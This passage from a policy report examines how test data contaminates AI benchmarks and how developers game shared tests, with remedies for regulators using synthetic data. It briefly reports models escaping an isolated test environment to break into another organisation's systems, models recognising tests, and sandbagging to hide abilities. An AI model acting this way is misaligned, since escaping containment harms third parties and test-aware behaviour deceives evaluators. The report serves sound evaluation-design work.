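Unlike the FCA's transactions, AMLworld and TransXion are available to anyone, along with their answers. These answers can end up in a system's training data and inflate its score. This contamination can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

### How test data reaches a system

Companies that build language models collect huge amounts of text from web pages and code repositories, and may pick up any test posted there. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. In each task, a model must fix a real fault in open-source software, and the original fix is also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the fix or the exact wording of some tasks. In one case,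 Gemini did so from the task's identification number alone.

Removing every copy of the test from the training data would not have solved the problem. One task required a new setting that the instructions didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting, apparently from the release notes. People would write similar material about a popular synthetic test, such as tutorials and forum posts explaining which transactions are criminal and why.

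Test data can also leak through copies, because people who reuse a dataset often rename it, shorten it or merge it with others. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and found that it is often hard to trace who made a test dataset, when and how. After a few rounds of copying, a regulator's transaction data might no longer carry the regulator's name or any warning that it is a test. Even an unpublished test can leak if a company logs the questions sent to its chatbot and trains on them.

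An ordinary fraud detector is much less exposed to contamination because its developer trains it on a named dataset, not on the web. Contamination requires a specific mistake, such as training on the whole file instead of the part meant for training. The developer can also look for exact duplicates, which is easy in a table of transactions. This is harder for language-model developers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, altered copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as unaltered ones, and larger models are more sensitive to contamination.

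The distinction is less clear if a firm uses a language model to write its detector. A model trained on AMLworld's documentation might write rules based on how the simulated criminals behave, without the firm realising where the rules came from.

A test can also stop being useful when its answer is published, even if the test itself stays private. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that paper's improvement. Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's technique, SDPO, and searched for that name in the code it was given. Owen and Bye attribute its score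 mostly to memorisation. Knowing the technique didn't guarantee a high score, since Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by the remedy each requires. The table gives an example of each type for a synthetic test.

| Type | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
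| Direct | The test transactions and their labels were in the training data | Keep the test items secret |
| Derivative | A model has read the published case reports that the invented patients imitate | Use unpublished sources, or questions that require combining several sources |
| Temporal | A test asks which companies will fail, and the model has since read the news | Ask about events that haven't happened yet |
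| Distributional | The items are new but follow a pattern the system has already learned | Vary the items and compare the scores |
| Acquired | An AI agent finds the answers online during the test | Cut off internet access and review what the agent did |

Keeping a test secret can prevent AI systems from training on the test itself, but not on public material that the test was based on. Synthetic data based on confidential records should largely avoid the second problem, since the records aren't public. Invented therapy conversations are more vulnerable to it if the language model that wrote them drew on published cases.

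The fifth type matters mainly for AI agents that can use a computer. Cutting off their internet access usually works, but not always. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test with safeguards deliberately relaxed escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them any of the test answers.

### How much exposure raises a score

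Suppose a system can truly solve a share p of the items in a test and has memorised a random share m of the answers. It gets all the memorised items right, plus a share p of the rest:

score = m + (1 − m) × p

If an AI system can solve 60% of a test's items unaided and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, it scores 25% + 75% × 60% = 70%. It would rank above a system that solves 65% and has memorised none. The 70% figure assumes that the first system could have solved 60% of the memorised items anyway. If it could have solved all of them, it would still score 60%, and if it could have solved none, it would score 85%.

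Strong systems have less to gain from memorising test items. A system that can already solve 95% of the items without memorising them would gain only about one percentage point by memorising a random quarter of them.

Models don't always memorise the test data they are trained on, so finding a test in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the score. Singh (2026) measured the effect directly in *LeakScale*, using 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. The correct answer was arbitrary, so a model couldn't work it out by being good at programming. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half, so exactly one copy had seen the answer to each task.

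The copies trained without the answers got about 25% right, the score expected from guessing. Training on the answers raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. By the formula above, this is as if the models had memorised 4% to 14% of the answers, even though each answer appeared 64 times in training. These figures depend on the training settings, so they don't predict how much a commercial model's score would rise if its training data included a test published online.

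Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain. When Singh also changed the structure of the data or the commands in each task, the gain was still between 2.8 and 5.6 points. A public body therefore can't assume that paraphrasing a leaked test will make it usable again.

### How researchers measure contamination

One way to check whether models have memorised a published test is to write a new test that closely resembles it and see whether scores fall. Researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Their new set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems written by people (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Some models scored up to 8% lower on it. Models with larger drops were generally more likely to generate the text of the old problems, which suggests that they had memorised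 some of them.

The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. This might be because they had not seen the old problems, or because they were good enough to solve new ones anyway. The researchers thought the second explanation more likely, so a stable score does not prove that a model never saw the test.

The new test also has to be as difficult as the old one. The team checked this by giving participants 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and participants solved about four from either set. Matching the difficulty this closely took a lot of work, and the team discarded more than 40% of the problems it started with.

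A supplier of synthetic data can make a much closer match by running its generator again. The old and new records follow exactly the same patterns, so any drop in performance that isn't due to chance must come from training or tuning on the particular records published. If a detector catches 70% of the crimes in the published data and 60% in the new data, the formula suggests that it memorised about a quarter of the published ones. Both sets need to be large, because a ten-point difference could easily be due to chance with 100 crimes in each, but almost certainly isn't with 1,000.

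Another method is to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. Truong and colleagues cite an early example in which GPT-4 solved all of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this comparison can miss exposure. It used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored about two points higher, on average, on questions from papers published after their cut-offs.

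The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the summaries of similar papers. This time, most models did worse on the later papers. When another model marked the answers, three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower, and three newer ones scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower. The models had probably read many of the earlier papers, but this helped only when a question kept the original wording.

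This seems to conflict with Singh's finding that exposure still helps models when the tasks are reworded. However, Singh's models had been trained repeatedly on the exact answer to each task, while the models in *Test of Time* had at most been trained on a paper that someone later used to write a difficult question. Rewriting probably works better against casual exposure to source material than against training on the answers.

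Testers can also check a model's behaviour for signs of memorisation, most simply by asking it to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about each SWE-bench task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach between turns. A model that recites an answer word for word has almost certainly seen it, but one that doesn't may still have benefited from seeing it. A public body could similarly show a model the first rows of a published synthetic file and ask for the next ones.

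Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, use a subtler method to detect whether a model has seen a dataset. They give the model part of a document and ask it to predict the next word, then repeat this with extracts from three similar documents placed before the text. If the model has never seen the document, the extracts tend to improve its predictions. If it has memorised the document, they are more likely to make its predictions worse. On 11 open models whose training data is known, the method ranked a dataset the model had seen above one it hadn't about 95% of the time.

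The method worked much less well on five frontier models that the team could access only through their developers' services. Two Claude models usually replied as if in a conversation instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had very likely seen scored close to datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues think the signal weakens as models improve, because the extracts can change few guesses when a model already predicts most words correctly.

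Later training can also hide the evidence that a model has seen test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a small model on questions from six tests and then gave it a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for good answers. Most detection methods became less accurate, but the model still scored about 46% on average, against 41% for a model that had never seen the questions. Many developers use reinforcement learning routinely, so even an honest developer could remove the signs of contamination without removing its effect on scores.

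Outsiders can't reliably detect contamination, so they depend on what developers disclose, which is usually very little. Angulo and colleagues had two people check 38 documents that report test scores, including developers' own reports, research papers and independent evaluations. Only 5% fully described precautions against direct contamination, and none covered all five types of contamination. A public body could require a statement about each type with every official score. Angulo and colleagues sensibly allow "unknown" as an answer, since a firm that builds its product on another company's model often can't know what data that model was trained on.

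### Marker strings, passwords and delayed release

The easiest precaution is for the supplier to put a long random code, often called a canary string, in every file, with a request not to train on anything that contains it. Developers can search for the code and remove those files. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has probably trained on at least one of the files.

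Markers work only if they stay with the data and developers look for them. Someone who copies a table into a spreadsheet may leave out the line with the marker, and a blog post that discusses the answers probably won't include it.

Suppliers can also encrypt the file and publish the password beside it. People can still open the data, but a program that collects web pages usually won't. OpenAI recommends both measures after its experience with SWE-bench. The protection ends when anyone posts an unlocked copy, so passwords will probably delay contamination rather than prevent it. They are still worthwhile for a public body because they cost almost nothing and barely inconvenience users.

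A third option is to keep the test secret at first and promise to publish it later. The GSM1k team committed to releasing its problems by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Outsiders could then check the problems for mistakes, but by then the test would no longer be much use for comparing new models. The team had to send the problems to companies to test their models, so it reserved some that it never sent. If a model later did better on the problems it had received than on the reserved ones, that would suggest a leak.

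A regulator could do the same every year, publishing the previous year's transactions when it introduces new ones. But new tests can contain new mistakes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace the contaminated test and later estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken.

### New records for every test

Synthetic data allows a stronger remedy, which is to publish the generator and never use the same records twice. For a fraud detector, this could work as follows:

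1. The regulator publishes the generator and a practice dataset with answers.
2. A firm trains its detector and submits the finished version.
3. The regulator picks a random starting number, which determines the generator's random choices, and produces records that nobody has seen.
4. It runs the detector on them and reports the score.
5. It publishes the records and the starting number, so that anyone can reproduce the test.

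The regulator must pick the number used to generate the test after the firm submits its detector, because anyone who knew it in advance could produce the test and its answers. Publishing the records after the test does not harm later tests. The method also makes logging less of a problem when testing chatbots, because a company that records the questions will never be tested on the same ones again.

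Producing new test data is much harder with real data than with a generator. A hospital can't produce another 1,000 patients with a rare disease whenever a firm wants a test, and people who write new questions by hand have to be paid and their work checked. A generator produces new labelled records in minutes or hours. If it satisfies differential privacy, the regulator can draw as many records as it likes and publish the fitted generator as well. Without that protection, each new dataset gives an attacker more evidence about the source data, and the fitted generator may reveal even more.

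New records vary by chance. With 100 crimes per test, a detector that catches 80% on average could easily score 76% in one round and 84% in the next. With 10,000 crimes, its score would usually stay within a point of 80%. The regulator could also rerun earlier detectors on each new dataset to compare them with newer ones on the same records.

The main weakness is that a system can learn the generator's rules instead of the individual records. Suppose the simulated launderers always open their accounts less than a month before the first illegal payment. A detector trained on the practice data will learn this pattern, which will work just as well on new records from the same program. But real launderers may use accounts that are years old. Comparing scores on the old and new records wouldn't reveal the problem, since both would be equally inflated.

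The same effect inflated the synthetic scores in van Breugel and colleagues' experiments. Publishing the generator could make this inflation worse, since a developer could then produce unlimited practice data with answers.

Angulo and colleagues say that publishing the method for generating a test helps against direct, temporal and distributional contamination. For synthetic records, it helps against distributional contamination only if the generator produces real variety. Zhang, Da and colleagues say that tests that create new mathematics problems from templates usually change only the numbers, so they cover a tiny part of the possible problems. Similarly, a money-laundering generator can produce a million chains of payments through three accounts without ever including a different kind of crime.

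A supplier can reduce the problem by changing the generator as well as the records. If the planted criminals in the practice data use three intermediaries, those in the test data might use anywhere from two to six, or start with an old account. Under a procedure that Angulo and colleagues propose, the supplier would choose these changes before scoring any detector, then report each detector's scores on both the familiar and the altered cases. A large drop would suggest that the detector had been fitted too closely to the practice data, provided the altered cases weren't harder to detect.

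The supplier would have to keep some of these changes secret until the test, so it couldn't publish the complete generator in advance. It could still publish the general design and a practice version. Experts would also need to keep adding new patterns of crime.

### Mistakes that can't be withdrawn

A supplier can delete a dataset from its own website, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it or from models that have trained on it. This is usually tolerable when the problem is contamination, because the supplier can retire the test and make another.

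A privacy fault is worse, since replacing the dataset doesn't protect the people whose details the first version exposed. A better membership inference attack invented in ten years could be used on any synthetic file published today. Israel's birth registry covers children born in 2014, many of whom will probably still be alive in 2090. A public body therefore has to consider future attacks, which is a good reason to prefer a small ε or a simulator built without personal data. If it can use neither, it could release the data under contract to a limited group and pay specialists to attack it before deciding whether to publish it openly.

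## How developers game a shared test, and what resists it

Gaming means deliberately raising a test score without improving the ability that the test measures, whereas contamination can happen by accident. Gaming becomes more tempting as scores matter more. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that companies such as OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI test. That spending wasn't gaming, but it suggests how much a good score is worth. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are expected to inform the accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, so scores may soon have legal consequences too.

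### Fitting a product to the test

The simplest way to game a synthetic test is to tune a detector to the crimes planted in the data, as the FCA warned that firms might do with its data. Such a detector is at least tuned to something criminals do. A developer can also exploit traces the generator leaves in the data, which have nothing to do with crime.

Suppose the program that plants criminals in the synthetic data gives all their payments whole-pound amounts, while ordinary payments end in random pence. A detector that flags whole-pound payments would catch nearly every planted criminal but be useless at a bank. A dishonest developer could find this pattern by training a model on the practice data and checking which columns the model relies on. Real records can contain misleading shortcuts too, but they don't come from a single program that selects the criminals and generates their payments.

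New, secret test records will still contain the same trace if they come from the same generator. The supplier can look for traces before releasing the data by training a detector only on details that shouldn't matter, such as pence and account numbers. If the detector finds criminals more often than chance, the data contains a trace. The supplier can also use the program that plants the criminals to generate innocent customers with similar chains of payments, so that the program's quirks no longer indicate crime. These measures will miss some traces, so the supplier still needs to compare scores on synthetic and real cases.

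### Submitting many versions

A developer can also get a higher score through luck, by submitting many versions and reporting the best. Suppose 100 detectors are equally good. Each truly classifies 80% of records correctly, and their errors are independent. If a regulator scores them on 1,000 records, chance alone will spread out the scores, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points

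The best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the top detector should score about 83% (80% + 2.5 × 1.26). A firm that had made all 100 could advertise 83% for a detector that would get about 80% on new records.

| Versions submitted | Expected best score on 1,000 records | Expected best score on 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
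| 100 | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.0% | 81.3% |

Three points can easily change a ranking. A single submission of a rival detector that is truly 82% accurate would lose to the best of the 100 about four times out of five. A larger test reduces the problem. In practice, the gain from submitting many versions would usually be smaller than in the table, because versions of one product tend to make the same mistakes.

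A developer can gain more by using each score to design the next submission. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015, which requires seeing only the scores, not the test records. Suppose a test contains 1,000 payments, half of them criminal. The developer submits 100 programs that each guess at random but always give the same answer for the same payment. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses the answers of those below 50%, then combines all 100 programs into one that gives the majority answer for each payment. The combined program would score about 60% on this test, but only 50% on any other records.

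### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The clearest evidence about repeated submissions comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote on them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies privately tested several unreleased versions and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

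To test how much this could help, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Private testing also gives developers more of the users' questions to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received about 30%. In one experiment, the team replaced 70% of a model's training examples with data from the site. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

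LMArena's operators dispute much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say any developer can test privately, and that the policy has been public since March 2024. They estimate that choosing the best version raises a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. They also point out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions and that a language model marks the answers.

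The operators are right that the researchers' simulation doesn't establish the size of the advantage, because the simulated advantage depends on how much the scores vary, and the researchers chose that variation. Their paper also reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

The operators' defence of the duplicate entries is less convincing. They say, correctly, that the two scores are within the expected margin of error, but a developer who picks the best of many entries exploits that kind of error. Even 11 points could move a model up a place or two, since four models fell in the 17-point gap between the identical copies. New votes would remove the gain from luck, but not the gain from training on users' questions.

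The operators also argue that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is fair, because a developer who tests 27 versions may find one that users really prefer. But if only the chosen version's score is published, nobody else can tell how much of its lead is luck. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised the operators' first replies for ignoring this selective publication.

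Arena's current rules still allow developers to test several unreleased versions and see the results privately, according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. If a developer then releases a version it tested, its score remains preliminary until enough new users have voted. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but the rules include neither.

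A regulator with a generator could deal with the luck more simply by letting firms choose their best version on one set of records, then scoring that version once on a new set and publishing only the second score.

### Entering a version that customers never get

A developer can also enter a different version of its model from the one it releases. Meta's public entry on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 was a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the downloadable version.

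Meta admitted that it had used specialised versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results were "fudged a little bit", in an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. However, Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. A Meta vice-president had also earlier denied that the company trained Llama 4 on the tests.

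Arena now requires written confirmation that a model it lists before general release is identical to the one the public will get. For software that runs on a bank's own computers, a regulator could do better by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The bank could then check that it had bought the tested version. Every update would change the fingerprint, so the developer would have to submit the new version or admit that the score was for an older one.

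Even the product on sale may behave differently if it can detect a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Some recent language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. Kahn reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, found that Meta's Muse Spark did this more often than any other model it had observed. Meta found initial evidence that this might affect the model's behaviour in a small subset of tests, but decided that it was no reason to delay the release.

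A model that recognises a test might be more careful than it would be with real users. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can program a model to sandbag, which could hide a dangerous ability from a regulator.

Artificial-looking cases may make a test easier for models to recognise. Real users often make spelling mistakes and leave out important facts, while a language model may write neat, complete questions. Apollo's finding was about safety tests, so it doesn't show that synthetic records have this effect. A supplier could check by mixing synthetic and real questions and asking several models which are which. If the models can tell them apart, the supplier should rewrite the synthetic ones.

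### Limiting what developers learn from scores

A limit on submissions makes luck and probing less useful. A firm that can submit three versions a year would need more than 33 years to submit 100. But the limit also slows honest firms, and a dishonest one might enter extra versions under other companies' names.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, lets developers submit often but gives them a new score only if a submission beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise they see their previous best score again. Suppose a firm's first detector scores 80% on 1,000 records, and the margin is four points. If the firm submits 99 more equally good versions, there is less than a one in ten chance that any of them will reach 84%, so the firm will probably see 80% every time. The voting attack also becomes much harder, because the developer can't see which random programs scored slightly above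 50%.

However, an honest firm that improved its detector from 80% to 82% would usually see no change either. A larger test allows a smaller margin, because luck affects the scores less.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another method in 2015, the reusable holdout. The developer has a practice set, and the tester has a hidden set drawn from the same source. For each submission:

1. The tester scores the system on both sets.
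2. If the two scores are close, the tester returns the practice score, which the developer could have calculated anyway.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the system has probably overfitted the practice data. The tester returns the hidden score with some random noise added.
4. After a set number of these warnings, the tester stops answering and needs a new hidden set.

The threshold also includes some noise. The method is based on differential privacy. If no single hidden record can noticeably change the answers, a developer can't use them to fit the system to individual records.

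Both methods make a limited supply of test records last longer, so they are most useful for real data. A regulator with a generator can usually produce new records instead. Neither method stops a developer from exploiting traces that the generator leaves in the records.

### The face recognition tests in the United States

The main example of a sequestered government test is NIST's evaluation of face recognition software, which began in 2000. NIST originally ran it every two to four years, but developers have been able to submit software at any time since 2017, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). The tests were still running in late 2026. NIST now calls the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and runs a separate one for other kinds of face analysis.

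Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, describe how NIST tests a product:

1. The developer sends NIST finished software that is ready to run. NIST provides no training images.
2. NIST runs it on a few sample images to check that it gives the same output as on the developer's computer.
3. NIST measures its speed, then runs it on the secret images. The software may not learn from these images or contact a server. If it tries to connect to one, NIST stops all the developer's tests and deletes its reports.
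4. NIST publishes the error rates for each set of images, for particular groups of people and for different types of photo.

In 2019 NIST used more than 18 million images, including visa photos and police mugshots, to compare how nearly 200 face recognition algorithms performed on different demographic groups. The published results are detailed enough to reveal problems that an overall score would hide. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences in performance between groups persist.

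Several rules make gaming harder. Developers can submit to the main tracks only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test data. Under the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, NIST publishes every result with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw only before NIST has received the software, so it can't hide a bad score by withdrawing. NIST also rejects applications from generic email addresses and from organisations without a substantial website, which makes it harder to enter under many names.

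In October 2026, NIST added an entry requirement for its identification test, in which software searches for a face in a large collection. New participants must first reach a minimum accuracy at the simpler task of deciding whether two photos show the same person, as Singal reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. A regulator could use a similar rule to avoid spending time on weak products.

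The rules still leave room for gaming. The software doesn't have to be on sale, so a developer could enter a version made specially for the test. NIST's main results page lists only each developer's two latest submissions, so a developer could move a bad result into the archive by submitting two newer versions. If NIST kept using the same images, a developer could also tune its software to them over several years.

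The agreement also protects developers, because NIST promises to keep their software confidential and not to share it without permission. This should reassure a ten-person firm nervous about handing its detector to a regulator.

NIST's long record is good evidence that a government can run a secret test for a whole industry, but the test uses photos of real people, so it doesn't show that synthetic data works. NIST's answer key is also more reliable than a bank's labels, because NIST usually knows whether two photos show the same person.

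### Systems that testers can reach only over the internet

Many chatbots run only on their developers' computers, so some features of NIST's tests don't work for them.

| Feature of the face recognition tests | Does it work for an online chatbot? |
|---|---|
| The tester runs the software itself | No, unless the developer agrees to install the model on the tester's computers |
| The software can't send test data out | No, because the developer receives every question |
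| The tested version stays the same | Not reliably, because the developer can change the model at any time |
| Developers can get only a few official scores | Yes |
| The tester publishes every official result by name | Yes |
| The tester can use the same secret data for years | No, because the developer may have recorded it |

The developer might also recognise the tester's account and send its questions to a better model than customers get. To make this harder, the tester could buy access through ordinary customer accounts and spread its questions over several weeks. It could also repeat part of the test, with new questions, some months later. A large drop in the score would suggest that the product had changed, but wouldn't show whether the developer had cheated.

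These difficulties don't apply to open-weight models. A tester can download one and run it offline, much as NIST runs face recognition software.

### Hidden and random scoring

Economists and computer scientists have used mathematical models to study whether hiding the scoring rules reduces gaming. Some of this work belongs to strategic classification, the study of how people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm. Truong and colleagues apply some of this work to AI tests, citing a 2020 result by Braverman and Garg that the best balance between accurate decisions and the effort people spend on influencing them requires some randomness. An AI test could add randomness by using hidden questions that change each time.

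Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied a tester that measures two abilities and keeps secret how much each counts toward the score. Suppose a detector catches 30% of criminals who split their payments and 30% of those who send money through chains of accounts. Its developer has ten months to improve it, and each month of work adds five percentage points to one of the two figures. The table shows the final score if one ability counts for 80% and the other for 20%.

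| How the firm spends the ten months | Score if split payments count for 80% | Score if chains count for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All on split payments | 70% | 40% |
| Five months on each | 55% | 55% |

If the regulator announces that split payments will count for 80%, the firm will ignore chains. Suppose the regulator instead says it will toss a coin to set the weights after the firm submits its detector. Working on one ability then gives the same average score as working on both, 55%, but it is riskier, so a firm that dislikes risk will work on both.

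The regulator could also announce that the two abilities count equally, but a firm that found split payments slightly easier to detect would then spend all its time on them. Ederer and colleagues find that keeping the weights secret can work better than the best published rule if developers dislike risk and know more than the tester about their own strengths. A small firm that depends on one good score probably fits this description better than a large company with many products.

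However, hidden scoring can backfire. Truong and colleagues cite Ghalme and colleagues' work on the "price of opacity", which found that secrecy can make an algorithm's decisions less accurate when its designer doesn't know what people believe about the rules. Developers may also compare their scores to work out what a secret test contains. Those with more contacts would learn more, so a rule meant to be fair could favour established companies. These results all depend on the models' assumptions about what each side knows and don't show how much real AI developers would change their behaviour.

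Secrecy also makes it harder for honest developers to improve their products. A firm that receives only a score of 55% can't tell whether its detector missed split payments, missed chains or lost points because some labels were wrong. NIST publishes separate error rates for different types of photo, which is a reasonable compromise because developers can see where their software is weak without seeing the images. Separate scores for each type of money laundering would help firms in the same way. If the regulator also published each test after retiring it, firms could study their individual mistakes.

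## Who would maintain the data and answer for its faults

Most defences against gaming and contamination, such as generating new records and adding new kinds of crime, need permanent staff. The public server for the US Census Bureau's synthetic data depended on grants and eventually closed, so a supplier of test data should settle who will pay for this work before releasing the first version.

### The work after release

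Gosland and colleagues expect to need "intelligence feeds", or current information about what criminals are doing, to keep the FCA's money-laundering data up to date. Medical data also goes out of date. Synthetic patients based on Covid-19 records from mid-2020 would include almost nobody vaccinated against the disease, so a product that did well on them could still do badly on today's patients.

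| Job | When it comes up | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Add new cases | Criminals change their methods, or doctors adopt a new treatment | Investigators or doctors |
| Record known faults | A user reports one | Data specialists |
| Vet users | A firm applies for access | Lawyers and administrators |
| Repeat privacy attacks | Researchers publish a better attack, or the supplier fits a new generator | Privacy specialists |
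| Retire old versions | The answers leak, or a new version replaces them | Data specialists, and someone who can reach the users |

The FCA documented some faults in its data instead of correcting them, but a list of faults is useful only if somebody keeps adding to it. The supplier should also tell every user about a new fault at the same time. Otherwise the firm that found it could quietly adjust its detector and gain an advantage. A supplier can easily notify users who have signed a contract, but not people who downloaded an open file anonymously.

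Retiring a version makes it harder for buyers to compare products. Suppose a detector caught 80% of the crimes in the 2027 data but would catch 68% in a harder 2028 version. A rival tested only in 2028 catches 72%. The rival is better, but a bank comparing advertisements would see 80% against 72%. The supplier should therefore rescore existing products on each new version and put an expiry date on old scores. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) already advises departments to number the versions of a dataset's structure and set clear policies for withdrawing old ones.

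### Budgets and fees

Published budgets mostly cover projects much larger than one dataset. The EU and its member states fund four centres for testing AI products, with €40 million to €60 million for each and over €220 million in total, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. The health centre's 51 partners share €60 million over the five years to the end of 2027, according to EBRAINS's *TEF-Health*. That averages about €235,000 per partner per year, enough for a few specialists. The money also pays for much besides data, such as testing robots and advising firms.

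The City of London's plan for a shared store of synthetic financial data was far cheaper, at around £600,000 before running costs. A money-laundering test with five or six permanent staff would probably cost several hundred thousand pounds a year, mostly in salaries. Few governments would struggle to afford that, but the funding is easy to cut after the launch.

Running other people's software would take more staff time. LNE, France's national measurement laboratory, generally takes about two months to evaluate a medical AI system on a test dataset and write a full report, according to TEF-Health's *Virtual services*. Checking the dataset's quality takes about another month. A single team that spent two months on each of the 28 firms in the FCA's first sandbox pilot would need more than four and a half years. LNE may have to create the dataset and scoring method for each customer, so a standard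 test would be much quicker.

Fees could cover part of the cost. The EU's AI sandboxes are supervised programmes for developing and testing new systems. Under the principles in the introduction to the Commission's detailed rules of November 2026, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), small firms should take part free unless they cause exceptional costs, and authorities may charge larger firms the cost of the service. TEF-Health similarly gives small firms a discount and charges larger ones market rates. Either system would suit the ten-person firm, although a supplier that relies on fees has a reason to please its biggest customers.

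### The state of UK public data

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, recently tested how well public bodies look after the data they already publish. The UK government is planning a National Data Library to make public data easier to find and use, and has backed it with more than £100 million, according to its *National Data Library* (2026). The ODI built a small working version of the library, with over 100,000 files from six public sources, and had AI agents try to answer questions with it.

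The ODI's prototype National Data Library was fairly easy to build, but the government data had many faults. *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* reports that the team had limited resources and relied heavily on open-source tools. Simperl's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* lists vague titles, missing descriptions and inconsistent date formats. One important Home Office crime dataset on the government's data website dated from 2018, and the prototype couldn't get the newer version through the Office for National Statistics' automated service. Several datasets labelled "crime" came from different local authorities and couldn't be combined. Horton's *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* (2026) reports that even following recorded crimes through to charges or convictions was difficult. The AI agents often gave up on official data and used news articles or commercial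 databases.

The ODI's findings are a warning for anyone who wants departments to supply tests. A synthetic crime dataset left untouched since 2018 would still produce scores, and nothing in them would show that the data was out of date. However, the ODI looked at a large, mixed collection that many offices had published for many purposes. A department with one dataset and a team responsible for it should maintain it better.

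Some public bodies already maintain their data well. The ODI found the economic data from the Office for National Statistics clean, standardised and current, though it lacked attached descriptions. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity the foundation for AI ready public sector data* (2026) describes the National Archives' legislation and case law as already close to ready for AI. The government's guidelines say that much other data sits in separate departmental systems with inconsistent documentation. They also describe a team that wanted to use AI to analyse public consultations but first spent over a year getting several departments to align their privacy notices. A synthetic test that drew on several departments' records could face a similar delay before anyone fitted the model that generates the data.

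### What the EU's sandboxes and testing centres supply

Most of the EU's AI sandboxes don't exist yet. According to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), only Spain had one running in August 2025, and it began with 12 high-risk systems. Each country originally had until August 2026 to open one, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the deadline to August 2027.

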